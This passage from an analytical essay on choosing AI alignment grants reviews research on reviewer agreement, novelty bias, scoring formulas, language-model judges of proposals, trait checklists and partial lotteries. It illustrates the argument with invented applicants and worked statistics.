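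Reviewers seem to agree more easily on which applications are bad than on which are good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of cases when it was poor, but in only 33% to 35% of cases when it was among the best. More expertise made no difference. Part of the gap comes from the scale. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not, so two reviewers could differ a lot about a poor application and still both reject it. A hits-based funder has the harder task of telling excellent applications from merely good ones.

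Choosing different reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. They found several statistically reliable links, but most were small.

Adding reviewers helps more. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between individual reviewers' scores at two British research councils. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average scores of two separate groups of three would correlate at about 0.49, and those of two groups of ten at about 0.76. Few alignment grants get ten independent readers. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager did most of the work on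 a typical application.

Alignment researchers agree with each other no more than biomedical researchers do. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and had them rate 135 AI-written research proposals. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

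The researchers then paired up, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Across all the ratings, this did not bring them closer to colleagues outside their pair, and agreement with those colleagues was 49% after the discussion. It was higher, at 68%, only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

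Baig and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In 21%, they placed different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, an error a second reader could easily catch. All the proposals came from one model working from similar prompts, so they may have been more alike in quality than real applications. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one respected researcher's endorsement as a measurement of a proposal's quality.

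### Novelty and overruling the reviewers

A hits-based funder would worry even more about reviewers who agree because they all dislike unfamiliar ideas. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 150 short medical research proposals to 142 researchers, who each scored 15 without knowing who had written them. More novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

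Because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, it is fairly clear that their closeness to the subject affected their scores. The experiment cannot show that they were wrong to mark down novel proposals, since such proposals may be worse on average and it did not track their results. In alignment, both effects could hurt the same researchers. The few experts who understand an unusual mathematical agenda may be its harshest critics, while other evaluators may mark it down for being novel.

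The way funders combine scores can make this worse. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that relying on a simple average makes agencies conservative, since novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. The Long-Term Future Fund also averaged its managers' scores. Under its August 2023 threshold of 2.9, an application scored 3, 3 and 3 would have passed, while one scored 5, 2 and 1 would have failed with an average of 2.7.

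ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, lets its programme directors depart from the reviewers' ranking. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed its internal selection data and found that directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought very highly of them. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2017 when it relied on one enthusiastic review of logical induction. ARPA-E's directors used their freedom to fund more uncertain ideas, but the selection data don't show that those ideas did better than the ones they displaced.

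Li and Agha's data provide slight evidence in the directors' favour. About 1% of the NIH grants had ranks worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out, but staff funded them anyway. These grants received more citations than their ranks would suggest. But staff rarely made such exceptions, and they might not have chosen as well if they had made hundreds more.

Disagreement among reviewers does not, on its own, seem to be a sign of promise. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, most of which had about ten reviewers. Applications with better average scores later received more citations, but those with more divided reviewers did not. Only 11% of applicants had won funding, so the sample can't have included many strongly disliked proposals. An alignment funder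 would probably learn more from the reason for one reviewer's enthusiasm than from the fact that reviewers disagree.

### Longer grants and staged investment

A grant's success depends partly on what the funder does after choosing it. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied this in 2011 by comparing two ways of funding leading life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for at least five years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are usually shorter and tied to a particular project. The economists compared 73 Hughes investigators with nearly 400 scientists who had similar records and had won prestigious early-career prizes.

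One study estimated that funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also produced more papers that hardly anyone cited. A hits-based funder would hope for this pattern of more results at both extremes. But the institute had chosen its investigators for their promise, and the study could adjust only for differences that appear in a scientist's record. The investigators also received generous support, so the benefit may have come partly from the money.

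In alignment, the freedom to change direction helped Joseph Bloom but not MIRI's private research. Choosing the wrong person does more harm when the grant is longer. The Hughes institute was choosing among people who had already run successful laboratories, while many alignment applicants are students or recent graduates.

Venture investors handle the same uncertainty by investing in stages. In 2014, William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf described American venture capital as a series of experiments. About 55% of the start-ups that received venture funding between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the proceeds. They also found that, at one large and successful firm, the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only about 0.1 with eventual returns.

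This firm was good at investing even though its first impressions barely predicted which of the companies it backed would do best. It may have been better at rejecting bad companies, which the figure excludes, or at deciding later which companies deserved more money. How well a funder can make those later decisions depends on how informative the early results are. Suppose 100 alignment projects cost $1 million each and 2 of them will be hits. Funding them all costs $50 million per hit. Now suppose the funder first runs a $100,000 pilot of each project, and 80% of the future hits but only 20% of the others do well enough to continue. The funder spends $10 million on pilots and about $21 million on the projects that continue, and expects 1.6 hits, at about $19.5 million each. If the pilots were uninformative and 20% of both kinds continued, each hit would cost $75 million, more than the $50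 million it would cost without pilots.

Start-up investors can look at sales or user numbers after a year, but alignment projects, including those in Project Tailwind, rarely produce such clear early evidence. Staged funding should work better for alignment projects with quick experiments, such as work on sparse autoencoders, than for theoretical ones, where it may take years to tell whether an approach works.

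### Fixed rules against expert judgement

Scientists and investors may predict poorly partly because people use the same information inconsistently, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts with mechanical rules, such as statistical formulas, in predicting things like a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

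Most of those studies involved thousands of similar cases that could be checked against a definite outcome. Alignment grantmakers have no such record to derive a formula's weights from. That may matter less than it seems, because the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas with roughly chosen weights often beat experts, provided that the traits in them are related to the outcome. The difficulty for alignment is finding traits that meet this condition.

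The closest test comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts of applicants to the alignment training programme. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model graded their materials against a rubric, and for those who wanted to do empirical research a formula combined the grades:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

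The formula counted an applicant's research skills score in full if their experience was directly relevant, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with scores of 4 for research skills, 3 for technical skills and 4 for soft skills would get 3.65 overall with directly relevant experience and 2.85 with distant experience. The roughly 600 applicants with the highest overall scores went on to the mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

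According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the formula predicted the mentors' choices fairly well. In comparisons between a finalist whom at least one mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked finalist had the higher score 68% of the time. The figure for all applicants was 82%, but the formula itself had kept low scorers from reaching the mentors. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 71%, against 67% for the original weights in the same comparison, a difference within the margin of error. This fits Dawes's point that exact weights matter little.

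A formula that matches the mentors' choices won't necessarily find people who will do good research. For the 87 applicants who took a separate work test designed by Anthropic, the formula's scores had almost no correlation with the results (0.05). The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed a demanding selection, which tends to hide real differences.

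Earlier cohorts have a better measure, since mentors rated the fellows during the programme. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists how much of the variation in those ratings the information in the applications could explain:

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

The true figures are probably lower, because a formula fitted to so few people will partly fit chance differences among them. Nine traits unrelated to the outcome would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people by chance. No single trait was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, although publication record was among the most consistent.

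Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted which applicants got into MATS but had no correlation with how well mentors thought the admitted applicants did. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. But if MATS admitted weak coders only when they were impressive in other ways, a useful test could show no correlation among the people who got in. MATS could check whether this happened by admitting a few applicants without looking at their coding scores.

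The ratings are also a limited measure. Mentors were supposed to judge several qualities, but most of the variation in their ratings reflected a single overall impression. A mentor who shares the programme's idea of good research will probably reward the same things as its selectors. The ratings are still useful because, unlike the final effect on AI risk, they are available for every fellow within months.

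Different kinds of alignment work also seem to need different formulas. Interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors preferred software engineers with good soft skills. Splitting applicants into these groups makes each formula more relevant but leaves even less data for estimating its weights.

A formula can stop working once applicants know how to game it. Some MATS mentors used a test of research taste, in which 393 finalists evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the test predicted whom mentors ranked about as well as the formula did. The test scores were almost unrelated to the formula's, so using both might have helped. But 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64 points on the test, the same as applicants in the top category.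 A rule based on the score alone would have put these applicants near the top, though mentors ranked only three of them.

### Language models as judges of research

The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to identify proposals with little chance of being funded, which people then check quickly before rejecting. Such models are cheap to run and can read every application, but researchers have only begun to test how well they assess proposals.

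Thelwall and colleagues had six models score 2,267 recent applications to the two British research councils. They averaged the scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, over ten readings of each proposal with slightly different instructions. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, a little below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between members. The panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so they were bound to agree with each other more than the reviewers did.

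The applications were confidential, so Thelwall and colleagues could use only small and medium-sized models that run offline, and the models were given just two sections of each proposal. Stronger models given the whole application might do better. Sandström (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested similar models on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 and found an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts. More text does not always help, as Gemma's correlation was 0.33 with titles and summaries but 0.24 with the full text. The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts, so using several of them adds less independent evidence than it appears to.

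A language model can match human judges at evaluating finished papers. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, an automated reviewer predicted the decisions of a major machine learning conference with 69% accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers on a different set of papers. But a funder has to decide before the paper exists. And if expert opinion is a weak guide to results, a model that imitated it perfectly would be a weak guide too.

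Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided this problem by using experimental results as the standard. Open Philanthropy partly funded the work. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and recorded which had done better on several benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended. The trained model picked the better idea 77% of the time, while standard models at the time did no better than guessing.

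Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five judging each pair. The majority view was right for 22 pairs and the trained model was right for 29. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have raised the researchers' total to 27. On 33 comparisons that involved unpublished ideas, the model was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the model less accurate, so it may be fairer than people in that respect.

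This is the most promising result for a funder who wants to choose between two methods with a shared benchmark, but it doesn't help the funder decide whether the benchmark matters. Many of the hardest choices in alignment are between projects with no common measure, such as a study of deception in current models and a theory about future ones.

Baig and colleagues tested that kind of choice more directly. They kept 92 pairs of safety proposals for which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' ratings matched that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Models given examples of researchers' earlier preferences often just identified which techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, a model trained on a funder's past grant decisions might imitate the tastes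 of the funder's managers.

Models do better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

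Each of these tasks had a clear score, which alignment problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required new ideas.

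*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI models choose their own research questions. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, forecast the results and ranked their proposals. A separate AI agent then tried to run all of them, including the ones ranked last. Almost all studies of grants lack results for the rejected proposals, but this design provides them. The models' forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice from five. But always picking the experiment the model wrote down first would have worked about as well.

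| Test | What the AI judged | Standard | AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | 2,267 grant applications | Individual reviewers' scores | Correlation of 0.19 | 0.24 between reviewers |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 pairs of research ideas | Benchmark results | 64% correct | 49% for a majority of five experts |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of safety proposals | A confident researcher's preference | 60% agreement | 77% for other researchers |
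| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiments on eight set tasks | Score reached for computing time used | 2.3 times as efficient | Best expert attempt |
| Kanke | 415 of the models' own experiments | AI auditors' ratings | Best of five chosen 38% of the time | 20% at random |

Kanke's results also suggest that AI judges may share the human preference for familiar ideas. The models tended to list obvious follow-up experiments first and then rank them highest. When a fresh copy of a model judged the same lists, it chose original experiments, those that went beyond the paper, as its top pick less often than random selection would have. The AI auditors also favoured obvious experiments, and Kanke had no human ratings to check them against. Original experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others, but they less often produced the result their designers had specified in advance.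 A funder who let such a model rank its applications could fund more projects that work as planned and fewer of the unusual projects that hits-based giving is meant to find.

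## What a trait checklist would change in a grant portfolio

Nobody has measured how well any set of traits predicts good alignment research, and evidence from other fields suggests the link would be weak. But even a weak signal can be very valuable when a few projects produce most of the benefit.

### The value of a weak signal

Suppose that the logarithm of a project's value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and call its standard deviation σ (sigma). Projects then differ by multiples. With σ = 2, a project one standard deviation above the middle does e², or about 7.4, times as much good as the median project. A funder gives each application a score, which also follows a bell curve. The score's correlation with the logarithm of value is ρ (rho), which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The funder backs the share q of applications with the highest scores, and z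 is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the average score. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

Average value of funded projects ÷ average value of all applications = Φ(ρσ − z) / q

The numerator is the share of the total value that the funder captures, and the denominator is the share of applications it funds. If we weight each application by its value, the bell curve of scores keeps its shape but moves up by ρσ, so more of it lies above the cutoff. When ρ = 0, the curve doesn't move, and the funder does no better than a lottery.

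With q = 10%, z is 1.28. If σ = 2 and ρ = 0.3, the funder captures Φ(0.6 − 1.28), or about 25%, of the value by funding 10% of the applications. That is 2.5 times the share expected from choosing at random.

| σ | Share of all value in the best 1% of projects | Gain at ρ = 0.1 | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 9% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
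| 2 | 37% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 75% | 1.6 times | 3.5 times | 5.9 times |

Both σ and ρ are unknown for alignment. Funders who believe in hits-based giving must think σ is fairly large, so they should care more than other funders about small improvements in selection. If σ is really 0.5, a score with a correlation of 0.3 raises the average value of grants by only about 30%. The gain also shrinks when a funder accepts more applications. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 30% in 2022 and 2023. At that rate, with σ = 2, the same score gives 1.8 times the average value instead of 2.5 times.

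These figures compare a score with random choice, but in practice a checklist would replace or supplement grantmakers' judgement. If their judgement has a correlation of 0.3 with value and the checklist has only 0.2, replacing judgement with the checklist would lower the multiple from 2.5 to 1.9. Using both could raise the combined correlation to 0.36 and the multiple to 2.9 if the two are uncorrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the combined correlation is only 0.31, so a checklist is most useful when it picks up something grantmakers miss.

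The formula leaves out harmful projects, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. It also assumes that scores are as informative among the best applications as among the worst, but grant reviewers seem better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Finally, it describes an average over many grants. With σ = 2, the median project does only 14% as much good as the average one, so a small fund could improve its selection a lot and see no difference for years.

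Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the bell curve. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if an evaluator accepts a fixed share of candidates, shrinking the errors in the scores never lowers the average true value of those selected, whatever the distribution. This supports scoring the same information more consistently. It doesn't show that a checklist is better than a manager, because a checklist also discards information, which introduces different errors.

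### Two invented applications

A checklist could give an application 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five traits that funders already mention or that influential alignment papers seem to share. An application would need 6 points out of 10 to pass.

Two invented applicants each ask for $80,000. The first is a doctoral student with two papers on interpretability. He wants to test whether features that reveal deception in a small language model also reveal it in larger ones. The second is an ecologist who has never published on AI. She wants to use the mathematics of ecosystems to study whether large populations of AI agents, each well behaved on its own, can settle into harmful group behaviour. Of the three alignment researchers who have read her draft, two found it confused, but the third, who knows the mathematics, described a specific danger that current tests would miss.

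| Trait | What earns 2 points | Student | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem | A stranger could start work from the description | 2 | 1 |
| Early test | A result within six months could count against the idea | 2 | 1 |
| Relevant record | The applicant has finished similar work | 2 | 0 |
| Independent support | Two informed readers with nothing to gain give specific reasons | 1 | 1 |
| Neglect | Hardly anyone is trying it, and other funders are unlikely to pay | 0 | 2 |
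| Total | | 7 | 5 |

The student gets the grant and the ecologist does not. Doubling the points for neglect would tie them at 7, while doubling the points for a relevant record would put the student ahead by 9 to 5. Formulas with rough weights often work well, and *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) mentions a possible reason: their traits tend to overlap. Here, neglect and a relevant record tend not to occur together, because people with a relevant record usually work on subjects that already have researchers and funders. The weights therefore matter, and nobody has the data to set them.

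The checklist also gives no points for how much good a project would do if it worked. That is an opinion rather than a trait, but it is what a hits-based funder cares about most. The funder could partly make up for this by giving a second careful reading to any application, such as the ecologist's, that has full marks for neglect and at least one specific, independent supporter, whatever its total score.

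Serious flaws, such as dishonesty or a real chance of harm, should go on a separate list for a person to examine, so that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel them out. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli used a similar method to model experts' forecasts of which early-stage ventures would reach the market. Their model counted good and bad features separately and predicted 86% of later outcomes correctly, though always predicting failure would also usually be right because most such ventures fail.

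### Consistency, speed and strangers

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave different weight to the same endorsements and past work. With a checklist, they would at least answer the same questions about every applicant. Evidence from hiring suggests that this could matter. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied how a large American company chose whom to interview for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company hired 10% of the applicants its human screeners picked, and the paper estimated that it would have hired 32% of those picked by a rule trained on past hiring results. However, the company had thousands of résumés to learn from, and the study measured only whether applicants were offered the job and accepted it.

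A trait checklist can take hours to complete. The Canadian Innovation Centre, which advised inventors, rated each idea on 37 points, and Åstebro and Koehler report that this took five to seven hours. At that pace, the 878 applications that the Long-Term Future Fund received in a year would have kept two or three people busy full-time. A five-question checklist that took 20 minutes per application would take about 290 hours in total, but hurried answers would probably be less accurate.

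A checklist could also help people who don't know any grantmakers. In the example, an applicant with no endorsements can still get 8 points. MATS found that, of all types of reference, those from AI safety organisations were the most strongly linked to selection. They were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that link. Connections may therefore improve an applicant's chance of getting into the programme more than they predict how well the applicant will do there. To be fair to outsiders, the funder would have to find the independent readers itself instead of asking applicants to supply them.

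The best argument for a checklist is that it leaves a record others can test. The Canadian analysts stored their ratings, and Åstebro and Koehler later used a telephone survey to find out what had become of the ideas, including those the analysts had advised inventors to drop. Of 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993, 60 (11%) had made any sales. The analysts had favoured 148, of which 45 (30%) succeeded. Their forecasts correlated with the outcome at 0.38. Funders have never published anything comparable for alignment grants.

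### Overlapping scores

In the same study, the scores of good and bad projects overlapped considerably, and 70% of the ideas the analysts favoured failed. The analysts did much worse in a second sample of 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001. The success rates at each grade imply that they favoured 76 ideas, of which about 14 succeeded, and missed about 26 of the 40 successes. So a scoring method that works well in one period may not keep working, and alignment research changes much faster than the market for household inventions.

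Scoring can still help despite overlap. A correlation of 0.3 already implies a great deal of overlap, and the formula still gives a gain of 2.5 times when σ = 2. But overlap is a reason to give small differences in score little weight. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes ranking people within the top fifth of applicants as largely guesswork, and suggests that a programme can at most hope to identify those unlikely to succeed. A funder could likewise use the checklist to set aside weak applications and have people compare the rest.

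### When applicants know the rule

Language models have made some traits much easier to fake. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online labour market. Before these models became common, a noticeably better-tailored application improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort and predicted who would complete the job, but it stopped being predictive once the models were common. When they simulated the earlier market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

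Grant applications may be going the same way. Applications to twelve research funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared American scientists' proposals with other proposals by the same people. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were more similar to work that the agency had recently funded. At the National Institutes of Health, they were about four percentage points more likely to succeed and led to more papers, but not to clearly more highly cited ones. The study cannot show that AI caused any of this. Still, a hits-based funder wouldn't want to reward polished proposals that resemble its recent grants.

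In the invented example, an hour with a language model could probably raise the ecologist's marks for a clear problem and an early test to 2 each, giving her 7 points without improving her idea. That would be a good result if her idea was good but poorly explained, but the same hour would also help an applicant who had no good idea.

A funder can give more weight to traits that are hard to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this approach with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app predicted traits such as income from phone use, and participants could earn money by getting it to make a particular prediction. When the researchers revealed how the rules worked, accuracy fell by 23% for ordinary rules but only about 8% for rules that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour. Participants found it easier to change the messages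 they sent than the ones they received. In alignment, the equivalent might be to count how many strangers use an applicant's code rather than how many posts the applicant has written.

But the traits that are hardest to fake usually take years to acquire. Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) found that after Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool, the link between tailored cover letters and employers' replies weakened by 52%, while the link between workers' reputation scores and replies strengthened by 22%. They warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees want research funders to make a similar move, from judging proposals to judging people and their past work. The ecologist would do badly under such a system. A short paid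 trial or a live conversation would be fairer to her, but would take more of the funder's time.

### Yesterday's successes

A rule based on past successes will keep choosing similar people, so the funder will never learn how anyone else would have done. Li and colleagues tried a solution to the same problem in gambling, where a player must divide coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Their second rule ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances instead of the most likely one.

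Suppose that 40 of 200 past grantees with backgrounds like the student's succeeded, as did one of five with backgrounds like the ecologist's. Both success rates are 20%, but the funder can learn very little from five cases, so the ecologist's true chance could be much higher. A funder following the optimistic rule would pick her, and would learn something about applicants like her whether or not she succeeds.

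This exploration only slightly lowered the share of selected applicants the company would have hired. Li and colleagues estimated that share at 27% under the optimistic rule, compared with 32% under the ordinary rule and 10% under the human screeners. The optimistic rule also selected a far more varied group, with about 24% Black or Hispanic applicants, compared with 4% under the ordinary rule and 9% under the screeners.

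An alignment funder would gain less, because the bonus for uncertainty helps only when results come back in time to improve later choices. The company knew soon after the interview whether it had hired someone, while an alignment funder may wait five years for a much vaguer answer. The funder could still use a cruder version by reserving a fifth of its budget for kinds of applicants it has rarely funded and comparing them with the rest.

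### People who never apply

A scoring rule influences who applies, and reviewers can't score applications that were never written. Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* models a competition in which applying takes effort and people who expect to lose stay away. In one version of the model, even perfect evaluation discourages some of the very best candidates. If the ecologist saw that a relevant record was worth 2 points out of 10, she might not apply.

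The funder could explain that no single trait is essential, and could also seek out applicants. Manifund is considering a referral programme, or a database of everyone in AI safety that language models would search for people who should apply. Someone could apply a checklist to the people in such a database, since papers and code are public. But this would mostly find people who, unlike the ecologist, are already in the field and visible online.

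### Small first grants

A checklist isn't the only way to improve selection. The funder could also pay for better evidence before making a large grant.

Suppose 100 people apply and a funder has $1 million, enough for ten grants of $100,000. With σ = 2 and a checklist whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with project value, the ten best-scoring projects are worth 18.9 average ones. If the funder instead pays all 100 applicants $2,000 each for a short trial, it can afford only eight full grants. Those eight will do more good than the original ten only if the trial raises the correlation above about 0.26. At 0.3, they are worth 21 average projects, so a cheap trial can be worth funding even if it is fairly uninformative.

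The funder can save more by giving only some applicants a trial. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Making the Cut*, simulated admissions to a large American computer science graduate programme, with cheap checks first and expensive interviews later. Their methods either chose better students than the existing process or cost less.

A small grant can lead to a larger one. An $8,000 Manifund regrant started Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest after Manifund's co-founder mentioned it in a forum post. For the ecologist, $10,000 might buy a simulation and a clearer draft. These would be a much better basis for a decision than her 5 points, although a theory can look good in a simulation and still be wrong about real AI systems.

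### Independent regrantors

A funder who applies one checklist to every application repeats its errors across the whole portfolio, while several regrantors may make different errors. If ten regrantors each independently have a 20% chance of backing the ecologist, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if each has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project, that project has a 40% chance of being funded. Regranting therefore suits small projects with little potential for harm better than risky ones.

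Both figures assume that regrantors decide independently, but the backers of Timaeus did not. Manifund now lets people with at least $50,000 to donate make their own regrants, and it especially wants donors whose networks its existing regrantors don't reach. For example, an ecologist's former colleague would add more variety than another MATS mentor.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder draws lots among the rest. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small research grants this way since 2022, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The number of applicants has risen by about 70%, with more of them from Asian and Black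 backgrounds. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000, to 19% of applicants. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

How much expected value a lottery loses depends on how well the scores predict the value of a grant. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.3, funding the top tenth gives 2.5 times the average value. Drawing the same number of grants at random from the top 20% gives 2.0 times, and drawing them from the top 60% gives only 1.3. But if the scores identify bad applications and don't help rank the rest, choosing among the rest by lot loses no expected value and saves reviewers from arguing over their order.

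Lotteries can also save applicants time. In a model from *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), applicants waste effort trying to outdo each other when funders accept very few. If 45% of applicants qualify for a draw, the process is as efficient as a competition in which 45% win, no matter how few the draw selects.

In an ordinary partial lottery, a small change in score near the threshold can still change an applicant's chances sharply. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chances by more than 30 percentage points. It proposes a lottery in which the chance of winning rises in a straight line from 0% at a low score to 100%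 at a high one. On the example checklist, a line from 3 points to 9 would give the student a 67% chance and the ecologist 33%. The funder shifts the line until the expected number of winners fits the budget.

This seems a sensible way to use a weakly informative score. It would also make the checklist easier to test.

### A test a funder could run

Before the managers make any decisions, someone at the fund would score every application on the five traits and seal the scores. The managers would decide without seeing them and record their own overall rating of each applicant. Two and five years later, reviewers who know neither the scores nor the funding decisions would grade what each applicant had done, whether or not the fund had paid for it. The grades should include a separate class for hits, defined in writing beforehand.

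Following up with rejected applicants is the hard part, but it can be done. In their first survey, Åstebro and Koehler got usable answers from 75% of the inventors they reached and asked to take part. Rejected researchers may be less willing to talk, so the fund might pay them a small fee for a short report. Many will have found funding elsewhere or done the work unpaid.

The funder could then test whether the checklist predicted results better than the managers' ratings, or improved predictions when combined with them. It should also compare the checklist with the applicant's track record alone, since the other four traits may add nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual significance threshold, the funder would need results for about 194 applicants. For a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 783. The Long-Term Future Fund received more applications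 than that in the busiest year for which it has published figures.

Grants complicate the comparison, because people who get one will probably do more than people who don't. If the managers favor the traits on the checklist, high scorers will do better partly because they got grants. Li and colleagues faced a related problem, since they could see hiring results only for people the company had interviewed. A smooth lottery for part of the budget would help. The funder would know each applicant's chance of winning, so it could count a winner who had a 25% chance as four similar applicants. Comparing winners and losers with the same score would also give direct evidence of how much difference the grants made. The funder would also have to give a few grants to low scorers, after checking for possible harm, to find out whether the checklist wrongly rejects people like the ecologist.

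The new Transformative AI Fund would be a good place to start using a trait checklist. It has no established practices to change, and EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Those reports could also include anonymous scores for rejected applicants.

One fund could learn in this way whether the checklist predicts ordinary success, but probably not whether it predicts hits. If 2% of 878 applications were hits, there would be about 18. A useless checklist would have about a one in ten chance of ranking at least four of them in its top tenth. If the hit rate in a useful checklist's top tenth were 2.5 times the overall rate, that tenth would still contain only four or five hits on average. To tell a useful checklist from a useless one, several funders would have to use the same questions and the same definition of a hit, and combine their results over several years.
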